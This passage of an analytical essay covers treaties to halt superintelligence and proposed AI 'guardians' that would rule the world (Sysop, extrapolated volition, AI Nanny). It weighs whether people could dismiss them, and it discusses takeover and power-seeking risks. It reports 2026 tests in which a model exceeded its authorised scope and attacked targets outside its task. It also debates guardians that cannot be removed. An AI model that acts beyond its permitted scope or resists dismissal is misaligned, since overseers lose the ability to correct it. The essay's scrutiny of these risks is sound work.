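The share x should measure how much of what a state needs comes from enforcers, not how many states enforce, because losing access to the American market hurts more than losing access to Iceland's. A few large powers could then push the world past the threshold, and one large power that stayed out could keep it below. Large powers are also harder to punish, so a code could hold for most of the world and still fail to restrain them. If a state that can feed and arm itself would lose only 3 from universal enforcement, its expected penalty is at most 1.5, and it will break the code whatever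 the others do.

A code also seems hard to start, since its first followers lose out through their restraint and cannot punish anyone much. A small group might manage it if its members dealt mainly with one another. Suppose followers make up 10 per cent of the world but supply 60 per cent of what each follower needs. For them x is 0.6, so the code holds within the group, and it can spread as outsiders come to depend on the group's trade. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which collective punishment works if enough members of a group take part. Governments can do something similar with a treaty that takes effect only once a set number of states have ratified it, so that no state has to start alone.

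### Who punishes those who fail to punish?

The calculation leaves out the cost of enforcement. A country that imposes sanctions loses customers and suppliers, so it would do better to obey the code and leave the sanctions to others. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) call those who do this "second-order free riders". If these free riders prosper, others copy them, and the share of enforcers can drop below the tipping point even though hardly anyone has broken the code yet.

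One easy response to a breach is to stop cooperating too. Sripada, in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, explains why this works badly in large groups. If ten players agree to cooperate only as long as everyone does, and one cheats, the other nine must stop cooperating, which hurts each other as well as the cheat. If the agreement were a ban on a weapon, nine more states would build the weapon. Bostrom's code avoids this problem because its followers withdraw their favour only from the offender.

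Followers could also punish anyone who fails to punish, though somebody would then have to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that a strategy of punishing both rule-breakers and non-punishers can still be stable if being punished is harmful enough. A state that failed to punish would be punished itself, so it would take part to protect itself.

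The worrying result in "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" is that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, whether or not it does the group any good. A rule that every country must burn a tenth of its harvest could last as long as a ban on plague weapons if the punishment for refusing was worse than losing the grain. Everyone might privately dislike the rule and still punish anyone who broke it. Sripada thinks that punishment may help explain why moral norms vary so much between societies.

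Henrich and Boyd offer a different answer to the problem of endless levels of punishment. In their model, people copy partly what is successful and partly what is common. Suppose conformity runs from 0, when people copy only the successful, to 1, when they copy only the majority. Without punishment, conformity would have to be above 0.5 to keep people cooperating, which Henrich and Boyd think is far too high to be realistic, because new practices could then never spread. To keep people punishing, it need only exceed about

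eφ/ρ

where e is the chance that somebody fails to cooperate or punish by mistake, φ is the cost of punishing someone, and ρ is the cost of being punished. If e is 5 per cent and φ is a quarter of ρ, this comes to about 0.013.

The figure is so low because punishers have little to do when nearly everyone cooperates, so they are hardly worse off than free riders. They need to punish non-punishers even less often, since two people must make mistakes first. At some level of punishment, the disadvantage of punishing becomes so small that even a slight tendency to conform outweighs it. Punishment at that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation itself.

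Governments do copy one another, as Hanson observed about radio regulation. But the model relies on violations being rare mistakes, and a government that builds a secret weapon does so on purpose. Other countries may then have to keep up sanctions for decades, even though they would save a lot by dropping out. Public anger might help keep them in. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field evidence that people punish those who do not cooperate even when they meet only once, so voters may support sanctions that cost them money.

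Henrich and Boyd suggest that cooperative norms spread because groups that have them do better than groups that don't. This process needs several groups. If a harmful norm covered the whole world, no better-run society would remain to displace it.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs for the time being, and every other member promised not to acquire any. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, model parts of a draft AI agreement on this treaty. They note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the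 number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left.

The norm probably does not explain all of the restraint. Japan and West Germany had American protection, so they had less to gain from a bomb of their own, which means a small g in terms of the tipping point. The states that went ahead all had dangerous enemies and thought the bomb was worth the penalty.

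Countries also relaxed enforcement when it became inconvenient. The United States and several other countries imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2001 the United States lifted most of its sanctions because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and nobody punished it for doing so. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that did not accept full inspections.

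The treaty has still been a useful norm. Four additional nuclear states are much better than twenty, and the world has had time to respond to each of them. The same record would be a failure for a technology that could end civilization the first time anyone used it.

### Why rational powers fail to agree

States must agree on a norm before they can enforce it. Strong multilateral coordination is one of Assadi's three ways to avoid an unchosen future, and his account of the obstacles to it draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Even perfectly rational states can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them all, because they have private information or cannot commit to keeping it. Assadi accepts that irrationality matters too. In 1914, for example, the German, Russian and Austrian leaders expected a limited war, and they might have held back if they had foreseen its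 scale.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, each would suffer losses of 10 in a war, and both think A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. But suppose each has secret reasons for confidence, so that A puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent and B puts its own at 60. A then insists on at least 70 and B on at least 50. These demands add up to 120, so no division will satisfy both.

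States could share information, but the facts that would settle the matter are often the ones they most need to hide. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which would find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent the retaliation. Some facts, such as how determined a leader is in a crisis, are hard to prove at all.

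Even when both sides have the same information, a bargain can fail because they cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose A and B agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they split the territory 60 to 40. If the extra land raises A's chance of winning to 75 per cent, B can then expect only 25 − 10 = 15 from a war, so A can demand a new split that leaves B with little more than 15. B can foresee this and expects 30 from fighting now, so it may fight, even though A would promise to make no further demands if someone could enforce the promise.

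### Could verification and AI help?

Assadi describes several technologies that might make such bargains easier. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might some day let a state prove that it could retaliate without showing how. Reliable lie detection would let leaders prove their resolve, if it were invented and they agreed to be tested. AI assistants might help negotiators keep track of complicated offers and control their tempers.

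States could also deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. Assadi cites a proposal to do this in environmental treaties. With a deposit D, a state does better by complying when qD > g, however many other states are willing to impose sanctions. This would remove the tipping point and most of the temptation to free-ride on enforcement. The parties would still need to trust whoever held the money and judged violations. A government that expected cheating to bring a decisive military advantage might be willing to lose even a huge deposit.

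A more speculative idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement automatically so that neither side can back out. But each side would have to trust a machine that its enemy helped design. In 2015 a programming competition asked contestants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but contained a hidden trick. The winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

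Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems could coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, as some writers expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little about what they will do, and future technology might help deceivers more than inspectors. That seems right for intentions, but AI could make violations involving physical objects such as mines, factories and large computers easier to detect by searching satellite images, shipping records and electricity use. Someone would still have to act on the evidence.

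### Agreement without punishment

If values converged, actors would have less desire to break the rules, so less enforcement would be needed. If the gain from breaking the code in the first example fell from 2 to 0.5, the tipping point would fall from one half to one eighth. If the gain fell to zero, nobody would need to enforce the code.

Greater wealth might bring this about without anyone changing their principles. Suppose a state's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Two equally rich states can stay at peace or fight a war in which the winner takes everything and the loser falls to subsistence. If each starts with 4 times subsistence, fighting is worthwhile for a state only if it is more than 67 per cent sure of winning. At 100 times subsistence, it would have to be 87 per cent sure. Assadi mentions this argument but warns that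 the pattern is a fact about present human psychology and may not last. The argument also fits leaders who want comfort better than leaders who want glory.

Moral and political views might converge too, and Assadi gives three possible reasons. Some apparent conflicts of values may be disagreements about facts. A socialist and a conservative might both want to reduce poverty but disagree about which policies would do it, and better social science could lead them to agree. Or there might be objective moral truths that people will eventually discover, as they discovered the laws of physics. Even if there aren't, people who thought carefully enough about their own values might arrive at nearly the same ones.

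The first reason is the easiest to believe, because new evidence sometimes settles policy disputes. The other two depend on unresolved questions in philosophy, and people could reflect for a very long time and still disagree. Even near-universal agreement would not protect against a danger like "easy nukes", where a few hundred dissenters could destroy civilization. Agreement would help most with a technology that only a few governments or companies could build, especially if they disagreed mainly about how dangerous it was.

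### An agreement not to build superintelligence

Superintelligence may be such a technology. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's could escape control and kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Their main aim is to prevent an AI takeover, but they expect a halt to reduce other dangers too, including war and mass unemployment.

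The agreement would work mainly by limiting how much computation developers use to train AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform.

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI, and the drafters want exemptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

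To check compliance, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and let inspectors see what the chips were doing. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to perform 10²². The rule would therefore slow the forbidden runs, but it would not by itself expose a small run that lacked the required approval.

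The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ operations with one of 10²² after a little over four years, and eventually with home computers. A single invention can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by saving about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. Governments would therefore question researchers, protect whistleblowers and restrict monitored runs to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

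An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to approve any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that ran the inspections. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means.

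Whether such a norm could enforce itself depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. A government that agrees with the drafters that building one would kill everyone has nothing to gain by cheating. But if a government thinks it could control the machine, it might expect to dominate the world, and hardly any penalty would deter it. Scher and colleagues think leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger, but concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025. They also acknowledge that a government might abandon the agreement for fear that someone else was secretly breaking it.

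A few months earlier, two of the same researchers had compared this approach with others in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). In their judgment, an international halt carries a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, while an American project to win the race and control AI worldwide carries a high risk of loss of control and war. They give even the halt a medium risk of harmful lock-in, and call it an incomplete strategy because humanity would still have to decide what to do afterwards.

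### One permitted developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to continue developing advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else and tell cloud-computing companies to block them. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, and would move to more capable systems only if it succeeded.

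Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments. This gives countries with no chance of winning an AI race a reason to join. The leaders have less reason, because they would have to hand over their advantage. The proposal is also weak against governments because it relies on cloud companies, and a state could train a model in its own data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend export controls and closer tracking of chips for the longer term, but deliberately leave aside whether states would ever accept a moratorium.

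A monopoly on research removes the race among developers but may slow safety work, because one laboratory will try fewer ideas than many laboratories would. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might reduce it, though the network would be somewhat less secure.

### Would either arrangement be a singleton?

Neither the 2025 agreement nor MAGIC would be a singleton at the start. Each covers only AI and leaves taxation, territory and ordinary weapons to states. A council of the United States and China could not punish either country without its consent, so even on AI it would not be the stable alliance Bostrom describes, whose members cannot defect.

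Still, the norm might only need to control one technology. An agreement that reliably prevented a race to superintelligence would remove that coordination failure without giving anyone authority over the rest of life. It would not address engineered pathogens or the crowding out of human values, and each new danger would need its own agreement. A broader code would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a state that broke any part of it would lose the benefits of the rest. It would also be closer to Bostrom's singleton, including in its power to enforce a bad rule.

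MAGIC might become a singleton if it built a superintelligence that nobody else could resist. Whoever controlled the consortium might then be able to stop any rival, and to dictate taxes and borders as well. Hausenloy and colleagues explain how members would share the benefits in more detail than how they would decide what the superintelligence should do, though the voting rules would matter more in an institution that might end up ruling the world.

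Governments and companies have so far agreed to much less than either proposal asks. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks produced no common limit on training and no inspectors. In July 2023, seven American companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their AI systems for dangers before releasing them, but this did not bind China or any other state. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building before binding limits, so the talks could be an early step. But they also warn that AI chips will keep spreading in the meantime, and inspectors would have to find those chips before they could monitor them.

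## Can an aligned AI rule the world without disempowering humanity?

Governments dropped their sanctions on India and Pakistan when they wanted something from those countries. An AI guardian, meaning an aligned AI with lasting authority to enforce certain conditions on the whole world, would not need to win elections or keep allies. It could watch for violations everywhere and never tire of punishing them. But even if humanity chose to install one, people might be unable to remove it later.

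### The proposed designs

Bostrom imagines a nearly invisible superintelligence that would enforce only background conditions such as security. It might even increase the variety of life in its domain if this served its goals. He thinks a singleton need not have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding its own powers. But he describes no way for the inhabitants to remove the superintelligence, even if they had chosen its goals.

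In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that a friendly superintelligence would probably become a "Sysop", short for system operator. It would act as a single operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned as long as they didn't try to coerce anyone. If someone tried to turn their property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would block the attempt, much as a computer blocks an "illegal operation". It would also stop anyone from creating conscious beings in order to abuse them.

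Yudkowsky arrived at this idea by thinking about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are digital minds living in many independent communities. If a different AI ran each community and attack were easier than defence, an aggressive AI would eventually appear and destroy the others. If defence were easier, a community could torture its inhabitants and nobody outside could rescue them.

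In the card comparison, suppose each AI independently has a 1 in 52 chance of being evil. With 52 AIs, the chance that at least one is evil is 64 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for a single Sysop. This strongly favours the Sysop if one evil AI can destroy everybody. If communities can defend themselves, an average of one in 52 equally sized communities would be cruel, while a Sysop would have a 1 in 52 chance of being cruel to everyone. The expected number of victims is the same, so the risk of cruelty inside communities that outsiders can't enter is a reason to want a Sysop only if the Sysop is more likely to be good than the average community.

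The AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether to have a Sysop, based on its understanding of friendliness and on the facts. If it found that no single entity could be trusted with power, it would leave many civilizations independent. On a mailing list in March 2001, Jim Fehlinger suggested programming the Sysop to shut down once its clients had developed far enough. Yudkowsky rejected this, saying that the AI would give up the role if it judged that the arrangement no longer served people well. Fehlinger also asked whether all the clients could agree to abandon the Sysop together, but Yudkowsky did not answer this directly in his message.

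Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to choose the goals. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is nevertheless for box B. An AI would work out what all living people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that agreed. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something would require less agreement than making it happen. The AI would start with this procedure, but could rewrite it, replace it with a legislature or shut it down if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

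*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI that would control the world temporarily. The "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened this work. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than to people.

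Goertzel, an AI researcher, wants the Nanny to give humanity time to learn how to create a far more powerful AI safely. He says much of his personality rebels against the idea, and he compares the Nanny to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary. Installing it would require either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would prevent anyone from ever creating the more powerful AI.

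*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises three more guardians from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The "benevolent dictator" openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people are glad that it does. The "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. The "protector god" makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

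| Design | What does the AI control? | Whose goals does it serve? | Can people remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable enforcer | Security and other background conditions | Possibly those of the inhabitants or their representatives | The proposal gives no method |
| Sysop | All matter in human space, though it acts only to prevent coercion and abuse | Its own developed understanding of friendliness | No, but it would step down if it judged that its rule did harm |
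| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whatever people's extrapolated wishes agree on | Those of everyone alive at the start, as they would be if wiser | The programmers can stop it before the final launch, and afterwards only the extrapolated wishes can |
| AI Nanny | Surveillance, robots and dangerous technology | Those its builders write down | No, but it must hand over to another AI within 200 years |
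| Benevolent dictator | Society as a whole | Unspecified, though most people approve of the results | The summary gives no method |
| Gatekeeper | Attempts to build another superintelligence | Its builders' single aim | The summary gives no method |
| Protector god | Events that affect human happiness | Human happiness, including the feeling of control | The summary gives no method, and many people don't know it is there |

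The protector god scenario shows why happiness is a poor test of whether people have kept their power. The AI's subjects feel in charge, but they can hardly vote to remove it because they don't believe it exists.

### Four tests of retained power

Four questions give a better test:

1. Who chose the goals?
2. Who can amend them?
3. Who can dismiss the ruler?
4. How much can people still decide for themselves?

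The AI Nanny and coherent extrapolated volition differ greatly on who would choose the AI's goals. The Nanny's builders would write its goals. Even if every government approved them, most of the people who had to live under them during the next 200 years would not yet have been born. Yudkowsky's programmers would choose only a method for deriving the goals from everyone alive at the time. But he admits that the choice of method also matters, because different starting points might lead to different permanent results. If the first version looked bad, he would let the programmers try perhaps two more. He wouldn't allow sixteen tries, because the programmers would then be choosing the result they liked best.

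The Nanny would resist any change to its goals, though it would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting those goals. This would help if it had misunderstood its builders' request to abolish scarcity, but not if it had understood the request and the builders' grandchildren wanted something else. Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and accepts that the Nanny might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, every goal and rule could change, but the changes would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, and actual votes would count for little at first.

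Nobody could end the Nanny's rule before its term was over. Yudkowsky's programmers could stop their AI at any time before the final launch, or they could leave the decision to a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. He summarises the rule as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". After the launch, the programmers would have no special role and no off switch.

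He doesn't give people today a stronger veto because past generations would have misused one. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge from 1800 might therefore have prevented two centuries of moral progress. The warning is fair, but a judge who accepted it could excuse almost any horror by assuming that he was too backward to recognize it as progress.

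It is also unclear how much either design would leave for people to decide. The Nanny is not supposed to interfere in most of life, yet a machine that supplies the world's food, housing and medicine would influence nearly everything. Yudkowsky hopes that his AI would set only a few background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn. He also expects direct voting to take over gradually, as people become wise enough for their votes to match their extrapolated wishes. But the AI's procedure would determine when they were wise enough.

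The Nanny therefore fails the second and third tests for up to 200 years. Coherent extrapolated volition passes them only if a decision by a wiser, imaginary humanity counts as humanity's own. Yudkowsky's advice to human helpers suggests that it might not. He tells them that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to meddle for others' own good. He thinks a superintelligence could do much better, and it might. But if a government cancelled an election because it could predict every vote perfectly, the voters would still have lost something, even though the right party took office.

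### The dilemma of dismissal

A guardian that people can dismiss is vulnerable to whoever controls the means of dismissal. A general who seized the off switch could threaten to use it unless the guardian ignored his country's weapons programme. If he did use it, the arms races that the guardian had been holding back could start again, perhaps before anyone could build a replacement. Making the guardian impossible to dismiss would remove this threat, but then nobody could do anything if its goals turned out to be wrong.

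Even a small yearly risk from factions becomes large if the guardian rules for a long time.

| Yearly chance that a faction captures or disables the guardian | Chance that this happens within 200 years |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 2% | 98% |

Suppose a guardian that nobody can dismiss is safe from factions but has a 10 per cent chance of having the wrong goals. Now suppose people can dismiss the guardian, and would always do so in time if its goals were wrong. It would have the same 10 per cent chance of failing over 200 years if the yearly risk of a faction capturing or overthrowing it were about 1 in 1,900. That is a demanding standard, since few human institutions have gone 200 years without this happening to them.

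But the two failures need not be equally bad. People might recover from losing a good guardian, whereas they could be stuck with a bad one forever. If losing a good guardian were only a tenth as bad, the expected damage from a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would be 63 per cent of a tenth, or about 6 per cent of the worst loss. That is less than the expected damage from a 10 per cent chance of wrong goals. The choice therefore depends on how quickly the world could recover if the guardian disappeared.

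People could ask the guardian to obey a legitimate dismissal and resist a coup. It would then have to judge whether each attempt to remove it was legitimate, and a guardian with mistaken goals might sincerely regard every attempt as a coup.

A legal right to dismiss an AI guardian is also of little use if people cannot enforce it. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove this need. A guardian with its own robot factories would need nothing from its subjects, so even a general strike would not stop it.

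### Supermajorities, expiry dates and narrow mandates

A constitution might let people amend the guardian's goals or dismiss it only with a large majority. Let T be the share of votes needed, f the largest share that a faction could obtain by fraud, force or deception, and b the share that would vote against a guardian that had gone wrong. The rule works only if

f < T < b

With T at 75 per cent, a faction that controlled 40 per cent of the vote could not dismiss a good guardian, and a 90 per cent majority could remove a bad one. However, any group with more than a quarter of the vote could keep a bad guardian in office. China and India together have about 35 per cent of the world's population, so their governments could block a dismissal if they controlled how their citizens voted.

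The rule also fails if the guardian mistreats a minority. If it makes life miserable for 20 per cent of humanity and comfortable for everyone else, b may be little more than 20 per cent. Any threshold low enough to help that minority would also let in a faction of the same size. Yudkowsky faces a similar problem. He accepts that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even when wiser, their extrapolated wishes might deny the other 20 per cent any say. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI at the start, because he thinks at least three of any ten rights he listed would be wrong. He expects the first set of extrapolated wishes to add a bill of rights.

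A guardian that controlled the news could also lower b without harming anybody, by persuading people that all was well. Goertzel's Nanny could do this easily, because it would be far more capable than the people it governed.

Blocking a single action could take fewer votes than dismissing the guardian, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should take less agreement than doing it. For example, a quarter of the world's voters might be able to veto a new regulation. But if the veto also covered enforcement, large countries and their allies could use it to block their own disarmament. The Security Council veto posed the same problem for the Baruch Plan.

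An expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Goertzel's 200 years, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, is more than ten times as long. A long term leaves mistakes in place for generations, but a short one brings frequent moments of weakness. A renewal vote every 20 years would give a faction ten chances in 200 years to exploit them.

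A known end date would cause trouble before it arrived. If states expected the guardian to leave in 2300, they would start planning in the 2290s for the arms race that might follow, and each would try to hide its preparations. Having another AI take over immediately would prevent this, but people would have no more power than before. An end date also can't make the guardian leave. If it no longer wanted to go, somebody would have to remove the most powerful agent in the world.

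A guardian's mistakes would affect less of life if its mandate were narrow. The gatekeeper's mandate is about as narrow as possible, since its only task is to prevent a second superintelligence. Like a minimal world state, it could still be very intrusive, and it would have to decide for itself how much interference was necessary. If researchers discovered how to build a superintelligence on a home computer, the gatekeeper's mandate would authorise it to watch every home. The Nanny's mandate is more open-ended, because it is allowed to block any technology that threatens its other goals. The blocked technologies might include encryption that hid people from its surveillance.

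A narrow mandate can also do great harm even if it never expands. In Tegmark's scenario, the gatekeeper holds back technological progress forever, and nobody could ask it to reconsider. Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

These three answers work better together. People could give a guardian control of only the most dangerous weapons, for 30 years at a time, and let a two-thirds majority dismiss it sooner. A fanatical movement might still win the vote, and a corrupted guardian might still refuse to give up control. But the arrangement would give people repeated chances to correct a mistake, which the Nanny would not do for two centuries.

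### Is a kind master enough?

Some people would say that an AI guardian that people can't dismiss wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity, provided that people agreed to it and it treated them well. Individuals often bind themselves for good reasons. Governments give judges secure tenure so that an angry public can't remove them for an unpopular ruling. If humanity understood the danger of engineered plagues and freely chose a guardian that could prevent them, that might be its most important collective decision ever. Forbidding the choice would also restrict humanity's power.

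Yudkowsky makes a related claim, that his proposal never hands humanity's destiny over to an "external god". The AI would be carrying out people's own wishes, which would include anything they cared about, such as freedom.

However, even if 90 per cent of the world's eight billion people voted for a guardian, the other 800 million would be ruled without their consent and would have nowhere else to go. Future generations would not have consented either, and John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that parents cannot bind their children by contract. Goertzel's Nanny would weaken this objection if it abolished involuntary death, because many of the people who had voted for it might still be alive when its 200 years ended. But they could change their minds during the first decade, and their earlier consent would then keep them under a ruler they no longer wanted.

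The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican view of freedom, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The master may never interfere, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. Laws need not dominate citizens who control them. On this view, an AI guardian that people couldn't dismiss would dominate everyone on Earth, however kind it was and even if everyone stayed content.

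One reply is that the comparison with a human master is misleading. *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a message in the same archive as the exchange about the Sysop, argues that people fear all minds because they have only known human ones. It claims that if a superintelligence does not want to boss people around, they can be as well protected as if a physical law made interference impossible. A slave has to worry that his master will lose his temper, or die and leave him to a cruel heir, but a guardian with permanently fixed goals would pose neither risk.

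It would be hard to call the guardian a master if its behaviour were as fixed as gravity, but no list of goals settles every case in advance. The guardian would have to judge whether an unfamiliar experiment is dangerous, or whether a crowd outside a weapons depot is protesting or attacking. Its subjects would depend on those judgements and could not overrule them.

Another reply is that a guardian could free people from many other masters. A Sysop would prevent slavery, torture and violent dictatorship everywhere. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can be wholly free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of citizens could always combine to oppress the rest. If some domination is unavoidable, people may be better off with one gentle master who keeps the brutal ones away. A republican could answer that the guardian could oppress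 people as soon as it decided to, whereas such a group would first have to organise, which takes time and may fail.

Republicans need not reject every guardian. Pettit gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. The friend does not dominate the owner, because the owner still controls the arrangement, even though he can't change it at once. Similarly, people might be able to recall a guardian on ten years' notice. The delay would protect the guardian from a sudden panic or a coup, but a bad guardian could do a lot of damage in ten years and prepare to stay in power.

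The two sides also disagree about whether a ruler should answer objections. Pettit thinks free citizens must be able to challenge what their rulers do and get a hearing. Yudkowsky suggests that complete silence might be an appropriate response from his AI when someone disagrees with it, because he worries that people would stop thinking for themselves if a superior mind argued with them. That worry about persuasion is reasonable, but a citizen whose business the AI had closed would probably want an explanation.

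If disempowerment means the lasting loss of people's collective ability to decide their own future, then a guardian they can never dismiss disempowers them in whatever it controls, even if they once agreed to it and it is always kind. How much this matters depends on what it controls. Few people would miss humanity's ability to start a nuclear war, but many would miss deciding how to educate their children. The loss is also not always an existential catastrophe. People might live long and splendid lives under a benevolent dictator for millions of years, and those who value self-government only for its results would have little reason to object.

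### Everything depends on alignment

All of this assumes that the guardian does what its principals intend. If it doesn't, the founding vote and the constitution will have helped an AI takeover succeed, because people will have given the guardian its surveillance system and robots.

An AI is harder to align with more ambitious goals. In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky proposes using extrapolated volition with a very advanced AI only if its makers are "extremely confident" that they can align it on complicated targets. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build, because it would be only moderately superhuman and would not radically rewrite itself. But according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

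Goertzel is probably right that goals are easier to preserve in a machine that doesn't keep redesigning itself. But the Nanny would still need to understand what a strong majority would oppose, and to care about this while controlling the world's robots. He also dismisses the concern that AI systems will tend to seek power, because he thinks it applies mainly to systems competing with equals. But resources are useful for almost any goal. A Nanny ordered to abolish disease could work faster with more laboratories and robots, even without a rival.

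Present AI systems don't meet the standard even for much smaller jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with some of the safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task, without anyone asking it to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*).

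These results are not a forecast of how a future guardian would behave, and the first problem came to light before the model's release, which is encouraging. But a guardian would need to be far more reliable than an ordinary product. If it made 1,000 important decisions a day and exceeded its authority in one out of 10,000, it would do so about 36 times a year. Some of these mistakes might be harmless, but one could involve the world's nuclear weapons.

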